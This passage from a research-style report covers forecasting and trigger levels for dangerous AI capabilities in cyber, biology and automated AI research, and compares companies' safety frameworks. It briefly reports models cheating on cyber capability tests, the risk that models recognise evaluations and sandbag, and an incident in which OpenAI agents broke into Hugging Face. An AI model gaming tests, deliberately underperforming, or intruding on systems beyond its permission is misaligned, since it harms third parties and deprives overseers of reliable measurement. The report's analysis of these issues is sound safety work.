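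AISI's set of short, self-contained tasks is also close to saturation. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with the low token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without a token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. AISI kept the low limit partly so that it could continue comparing models, although this understates what they can do.

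AISI runs harder tests on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, which it did in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results are an unreliable guide to attacks on a well-guarded company. In July 2026 AISI also announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Scores can therefore overstate models' abilities if cheating goes undetected, or understate them if budgets are low.

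### How long before anyone can download the capability

A developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but not users of an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The delay between closed and open-weight models reaching the same capability therefore predicts how long defenders have before that capability spreads beyond its developer's control.

| Evaluator | Date | Estimated delay on cyber tasks |
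|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures come from its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports the lower end of the July range. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. The October estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for the next version, GLM-5.3. The July and October estimates don't show that the delay grew, because they come from different organisations' tests and their ranges overlap.

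By Epoch AI's estimate, a cyber capability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 should reach an open-weight model in June or July 2027. This extrapolation is more useful than a doubling time because the capability already exists and the only uncertainty is how soon others will copy it. The estimate could still fail after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

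Cost matters as well as the date. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, but only using flaws that the developers had already fixed in unreleased versions.

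### The virology test and the forecasts about it

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107, so a model can beat them and still get most of those questions wrong.

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most of them expected it to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late.

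The experts predicted that AI would reach this level some time after 2030. The institute says that models reached it in the months after the survey, and o3 itself came out in April. Missing an event that was so close is a serious error, but the experts did not misjudge a published result or predict something that AI could already do. They also had no expert score to work from, because *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the institute only measured the virologists' teams after the survey.

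The same people also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI then matched that team. Yet when the institute asked 77 other forecasters and experts a similar question later in 2025, their median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

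If the first panel had been right about what the test result meant, the later estimate should have been much higher. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But people may well take a test less seriously once a model has passed it. The first panel may also have treated an early pass as a sign of fast AI progress in general, which would raise the risk by more than the virology knowledge alone. Either way, we can't simply take a conditional forecast of this kind as the current estimate once the condition has come true.

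AISI's own biology tests show the same pattern for knowledge. People with doctorates scored 44% on its questions about failed biology experiments, while the best models scored about 84% by late 2025.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

A person who wants to do something dangerous in biology needs more than correct answers. Epoch AI has argued that existing tests leave out physical obstacles, which are the main reason some people doubt that language models add much risk.

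The nonprofit Active Site tested this directly in mid-2025, in an experiment described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use several leading language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Both groups had all the materials they needed but few instructions. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

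Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from the panel of 77:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five of 76 people succeeding without AI and four of 77 with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million, so the median forecast was clearly too high. A smaller benefit is harder to rule out, because a true rate of 10% would produce four or fewer successes about 11% of the time.

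Virologists made the worst predictions of the absolute numbers, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But judging by the medians, they expected AI to make a smaller proportional difference than superforecasters did, and their expectation was closer to the result.

These results and the virology test involve the same generation of models. METR (2026) notes that, a few months before the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. Forecasters expected that test score years later than it came and greatly overestimated its practical effect.

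However, some evidence suggests that AI helps non-experts. In an AISI study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). But writing a plan is only part of the work. AISI also says that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Determination may explain part of that link, since determined people probably both ask AI more questions and try harder.

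The trial's models are now well over a year old, so its 5.2% success rate is a poor estimate for the end of 2026. After seeing the result, the panel expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size could hardly test the 2026 forecast, because the difference between 5.2% and 7% of 77 people is one or two people. A large change would show up clearly. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the panel's median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

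### Task length as a measure of AI research

A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of every other capability. The longest-running measure relevant to this ability is METR's time horizon for software tasks, which applies because much of AI research consists of writing and running code.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years, and the best model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would double twice in 14 months, reaching about one hour by May 2026. METR's published result that month was 3.1 hours. Using METR's data, AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate for cyber tasks. As in Go, the forecast depended heavily on the baseline period. A forecaster who used only the most recent models would have been much more accurate,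 but would have had very few data points to justify that choice.

OpenAI has set dated goals for the same ability. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

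Taken at face value, the first goal was met on time, unlike most of the dated promises in this report. It deserves only modest credit as a forecast because OpenAI chose the goal, controlled the effort and judged the result, and people can reasonably disagree about what an intern must be able to do. With RoboCup or the driverless taxis, outsiders could at least see that the promised result had not happened.

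METR's trend gives a rough check on the second goal. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubling every 4.2 months, the 80% horizon would reach about 117 hours in March 2028, or roughly three working weeks. With a seven-month doubling time, it would reach about 27 hours. Researchers often spend months on a project, and they also have to choose the question. So the goal seems to require either faster progress than the recent trend or a fairly modest definition of "researcher". Faster progress is quite possible because AI already does part of the work. Reliability below 80% would also be enough if other programs could catch the mistakes.

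### A threshold that depends on a forecast

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Anthropic's safety policy has one for progress that AI itself accelerates, and it applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". (Five days earlier METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.)

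With an ordinary threshold, a developer runs a test and acts if the score is high enough. Here the developer acts because it believes something will happen, so the threshold is a forecasting question and the developer is the forecaster.

Companies have good reason to prepare before they have proof, because measurement takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, it grows by about half in 11 weeks, so a company that waited for proof would be preparing for a model it had already surpassed. The cyber results also support preparing early, since the two models of April 2026 exceeded a trend that AISI had revised only two months before.

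The drawback is that "expect" can mean several things, so two honest companies with the same beliefs could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a company's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and its staff think there is a 60% chance that next year's rate will be 1.5 times the old one and a 40% chance that it will be three times. The average is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.1, which is over the threshold, but the most likely outcome is 1.5, which is under it.

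Outsiders also have little way to check a company's expectations, which rest on unreleased models and private plans, whereas they can repeat a test or ask an evaluator to. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing a threshold could lower its forecast. Anthropic's statement went in the other direction, which makes it more credible, although it appeared in a securities filing, where companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong.

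It will also be hard to tell from later events whether the judgement was right. If the acceleration never comes, Anthropic may have made a poor forecast, or it may have given the event a 60% chance and been unlucky. Others could calculate a Brier score for the forecast only if Anthropic published a probability, a date and a rate of progress.

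## Building a forecasting target for a dangerous capability

A forecasting target is a measurable future event with resolution criteria, to which people assign dated probabilities. For a dangerous capability, its main purpose is to help a developer or government decide when to start preparing. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that starts only when a model crosses the capability threshold will have the dangerous model before the safeguards. The company needs to start at a lower test result, called a trigger level, that leaves enough time to finish the safeguards before any model crosses the threshold.

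On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack. The tests that suggested this were only a few days old, so OpenAI had very little notice. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. By then, the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these delays partly to Astra and partly to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

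### Design rules and where they fail

RoboCup's goal leaves open whether winning on penalties counts, which matters little while robots are far from beating a World Cup team. For a dangerous capability, evaluators should settle such points before anyone knows the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026. One open question was whether the threshold would be met if AI sped up research a lot but other causes slowed it by as much, and Anthropic decided that it would not.

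Readers still disagreed about the new wording. In November, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had done so. But Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

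If the wording of a forecasting question is set early, any mistakes stay in it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had in mind, did not require them. If the rule had been binding, the company would have had to do unnecessary work. When a definition turns out to be wrong, evaluators can keep the old question open with its original wording and add a new one, so that the old forecasts can still be scored.

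DARPA's first race had no winner, but the distance each vehicle covered still measured partial progress. A graded score can measure partial progress toward a dangerous capability, but it takes more work to design than a pass/fail score because somebody has to decide what partial success is worth. It also fails when the danger depends on completing every step in a chain. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes all ten in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its attempts. At 95% a step, it completes all ten in 60%. The score per step would rise by only 15 points while the chance of a complete attack rose more than fivefold, so evaluators should report both the score per step and the completion rate.

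Hidden test items need regular replacement, as in CASP, or developers will train on them. Evaluators should also run an old model in every round to correct for changes in difficulty. Laboratories give CASP its answers free, but nobody produces a similar supply of test items on biological weapons. Experts who wrote such items would be creating a hazard. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids that hazard by leaving out explicitly hazardous material, which makes it a less direct measure of the danger.

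ImageNet was useful for forecasting for about three years, and tests of dangerous capabilities can stop being useful sooner. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated. Evaluators should therefore build the next test while scores on the current one are still in the middle of the range, and run both for a while so that they can convert one scale to the other. This is expensive, since the human baseline alone needs 6,000 hours of skilled work if 100 new tasks take an expert 20 hours each and three experts try each one. The plan also fails if one model scores low on both tests and the next gets nearly full marks on both, because evaluators then have no mid-range scores to link the two scales.

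The last rule comes from Go, where handicap games measured programs against human ranks and hardware records helped explain AlphaGo's jump. Anthropic similarly defines its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons by comparison with people. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. This is sensible because people now work with AI, so a new human baseline would include its help, but nobody can go back and measure the 2023 baseline more carefully. Human ranks can also mislead, since Go programs that beat champions lost to amateurs who had learned their weaknesses.

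The inputs evaluators record should include at least the computing budget, the tools and the hours people spent on elicitation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. The main drawback is that competitors would learn something from these figures.

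### A worked trigger level

Suppose an independent evaluator has 400 hidden tasks, each of which requires a model to break into a simulated company network without help. The best model succeeds at 20% of them. The capability threshold is 80%, and the safeguards take a year to prepare. All these numbers are invented.

A success rate can't pass 100%, so forecasters often extend its log-odds instead, where *p* is the success rate:

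log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A success rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of −1.386. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or +1.386. Suppose the log-odds have been rising by 0.8 a year, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Time to the threshold.** The gap is 1.386 + 1.386 = 2.77, and 2.77 / 0.8 ≈ 3.5 years.
2. **Trigger on trend alone.** Preparation must start one year before the crossing, when the log-odds are 1.386 − 0.8 = 0.586. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.586)), or about 64%.
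3. **Trigger with jumps.** Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a jump worth three years of progress at the earlier rate. A preparation year with a jump in it then brings four years of progress. The company accepts at most a 5% chance of being late, so it has to allow for one jump and start four years ahead. The log-odds are then 1.386 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.814, which is about 14%.

Two jumps in the same year would still make the company late, but the chance of that is only about 0.5%.

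The best model is already at 20%, so the company should have started about six months ago. If it starts today, it has a 10% chance of being late. Waiting for 64% is much riskier than it looks, because a jump at any time before then would also leave less than a year. A company that decides at 14% to wait faces four years in which a jump would make it late, and the chance of at least one jump in that time is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

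Starting early also has a downside. There is a 66% chance that no jump comes in those four years, in which case the safeguards are ready three years before anyone needs them.

The trigger level moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Years ahead needed | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14% |
| No jumps | 1 | 64% |
| Jump worth one year | 2 | 45% |
| Jump worth five years | 6 | 3% |
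| Safeguards take six months | 3.5 | 20% |
| Safeguards take two years | 5 | 7% |
| Tests only every six months | 4.5 | 10% |
| Capability threshold at 50% instead of 80% | 4 | 4% |
| Log-odds rise by 1.6 a year, jump adds the same 2.4 as before | 2.5 | 7% |

The size of the jump matters most but has the least evidence behind it. AlexNet and AlphaGo were each a few years ahead of their trends by most reasonable calculations, so three years is a fair guess, but nobody could rule out five. The company has far more control over the preparation time. Cutting it to six months would raise the trigger to today's score and put the company almost exactly on schedule. It could also accept more risk. If it tolerated a 20% chance of being late, judged from the 14% level, it could wait until about 29%.

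A low trigger level needs a large test. With 400 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 14% will usually score between 11% and 17%, a range that covers about eight months of progress. With 50 tasks it could score anywhere from 4% to 24%, which covers two and a half years.

Few real tests have a trend this regular, but the rule also works without one. A panel of forecasters can estimate the probability that at least one model the company has trained, released or not, will succeed at 80% of the tasks within the next 12 months, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task. Preparation starts when the panel's estimate exceeds 5%.

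### Where the comparison with competitions breaks down

Entrants in a competition want the highest score they can get, but a developer testing for a dangerous capability may prefer a low one because a high score brings expensive safeguards and delays. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. A company that sells security tools, however, may be glad to advertise a strong result. AI companies run many dangerous-capability tests on their own models, whereas CASP's assessors don't know whose model they are judging.

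Even an honest developer may stop looking for a capability too soon. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than the company's own evaluators. In the worked example, if a determined attacker could get a score of 35% from the model that scored 20%, the threshold would be 2.5 years away instead of 3.5.

The best model may also be one that outsiders have never seen. Google requires a full capability assessment before a model's first external release, but its staff may have used the model for months by then. If the company in the example has an internal model six months ahead of its public one, the internal model would score 27% when the public one scores 20%. After correcting for the weak elicitation, the real figure is about 45%, only two years from the threshold. The company would have missed even the 29% trigger without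 knowing it.

Unlike a protein or a Go board, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was under evaluation. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI lists this among the risks for which it is still developing tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, or look for signs of recognition inside the model, but they can't be sure how much ability a model is hiding, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

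A more awkward difference is that publicity could be harmful. Fei-Fei Li wanted the widest possible audience for ImageNet, and DARPA offered prizes to speed up the technology. A public target for cyberattack could speed up attackers' work by showing them which attacks a model can now carry out, and rival developers might train towards it. The best compromise is probably to publish the scores and the resolution criteria but keep the tasks secret. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluator that the tasks are good measures, so at least one other organisation should be able to inspect them.

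### How current frameworks define thresholds and margins

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, most of which define capability thresholds and compare them with test results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The table compares three companies with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, and with California's law SB 53. The OpenAI row draws on the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

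| Framework | Capability threshold | Warning test | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Described in words, such as replacing all its research staff at up to five times the cost | No fixed tests; a written argument from all the evidence, every three to six months | No number |
| Google, April 2026 | "Critical" levels for severe risks, and lower "tracked" levels for some | "Early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds | Enough to last until the next assessment; no number |
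| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" if a model amplifies existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Capability tests and expert judgement | No number |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Evaluations at points the developer sets in advance | An "appropriate" margin; no number |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Each developer defines its own | Each developer describes its own | None specified |

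None of them gives a margin as a number, though Anthropic's first policy did. It required a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic had tested and the threshold, measured in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic illustrates an ordinary year with a threefold rise in computing and a threefold gain in efficiency, or ninefold growth overall. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. If the pace of progress doubles, a year brings 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth and the buffer lasts only five months. A fixed multiple therefore gives a company less time when progress is faster, which is when the company is most likely to need it.

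Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed often. Both reasons are fair, but outsiders can't tell whether the company has used up its margin without a number or a named test. The current policy does suggest that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might be sensible for automated research, and these would in effect be trigger levels.

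Google comes closest to the worked example. It designs each alert threshold to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment, and it may change the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. But it may also raise a threshold that a model has already reached if it judges that the critical level is still distant. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

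OpenAI's High and Critical levels could work as a trigger and a threshold, but a trigger is of limited use if nobody has decided what to prepare when a model reaches it. Safeguards for the High level must be in place before release, while those for the Critical level must also cover development. Earlier OpenAI models had already reached High for cyberattack when the company tested Astra. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version didn't specify the responses to Critical models, which probably helps explain why OpenAI had to pause work in August 2026.

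The EU code is unusual in requiring developers to forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier their models have already reached. The forecast may be a range or a probability distribution. If developers published these forecasts, others could score them.

### Should a forecast bind anyone?

The main argument for acting on forecasts is that test results come late. They describe models that a company has already trained, using research it did months earlier. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged in its securities filings that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" and that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Its policy therefore lets the company act on the progress it expects, as it did in November 2026.

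The objection is that forecasts are too unreliable to justify binding commitments. Biology experts' forecasts for the virology test were at least five years too late, while companies promised driverless taxis years too early. In the worked example, a reasonable change in one assumption moves the trigger from 14% to 3% or 45%. A company that delayed its products because of a forecast could lose a great deal if the alarm was false, and its less careful competitors would benefit. Anthropic makes a similar point about competitors. Its first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors also have strong safeguards.

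Outsiders also can't hold a company to a forecast it keeps private. Zinner notes that, according to METR, Anthropic had it leave out some material, including forecasts for future models.

Defenders of forecast-based triggers reply, correctly, that waiting for observed capability is also a bet that progress will be slow enough to leave time to act afterwards. In the worked example, a company that waits for a score of 80% will be a year late even if the trend continues perfectly, and one that waits for 64% assumes that scores won't jump. Both companies are relying on forecasts they never had to defend.

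But the reply doesn't show that a forecast should be able to stop a company's work. It is a much better argument for starting preparations, which cost less than a pause and which the company will probably need eventually. A reasonable policy would require a company to start building safeguards at a 5% forecast, and to pause only when tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI used that second standard for Astra. The pause might have been much shorter if OpenAI had already spent a year preparing.

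A recent OpenAI proposal, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), goes further and suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text before its later training, and lower values are better. Pachocki extrapolates that further "transformative capabilities" will appear when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which capabilities. Developers would commit not to pass a first limit until they had better ways to monitor AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* then called for shared safety standards along these lines, which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed as a fancy way of having no limits.

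Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. It has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects better methods. But figures from different companies aren't yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer to any fixed limit.

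Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan raised a deeper problem on 4 December. He argued that developers who face a cap on this first stage of training will put more into the later stages, which may be more dangerous, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same perplexity, but Anthropic's index of general capability puts GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. RoboCup's organisers met a milder version of the problem when they restricted dribbling and the wheeled robots' average speed fell. Limiting a single number changes what people work on, which makes that number a worse guide to the capability. Any limit on perplexity would therefore also need tests of the dangerous capability itself.

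Whichever measure people choose, it will be hard to tell whether a 5% forecast is trustworthy. If a panel correctly gave each of 20 independent events a 5% chance, there would still be a 36% chance that none would happen. A panel that makes such forecasts should therefore also forecast results that arrive soon and often. In the worked example, the trend puts next year's score at 36%, and a panel that can't get close to that figure shouldn't decide when preparations begin.
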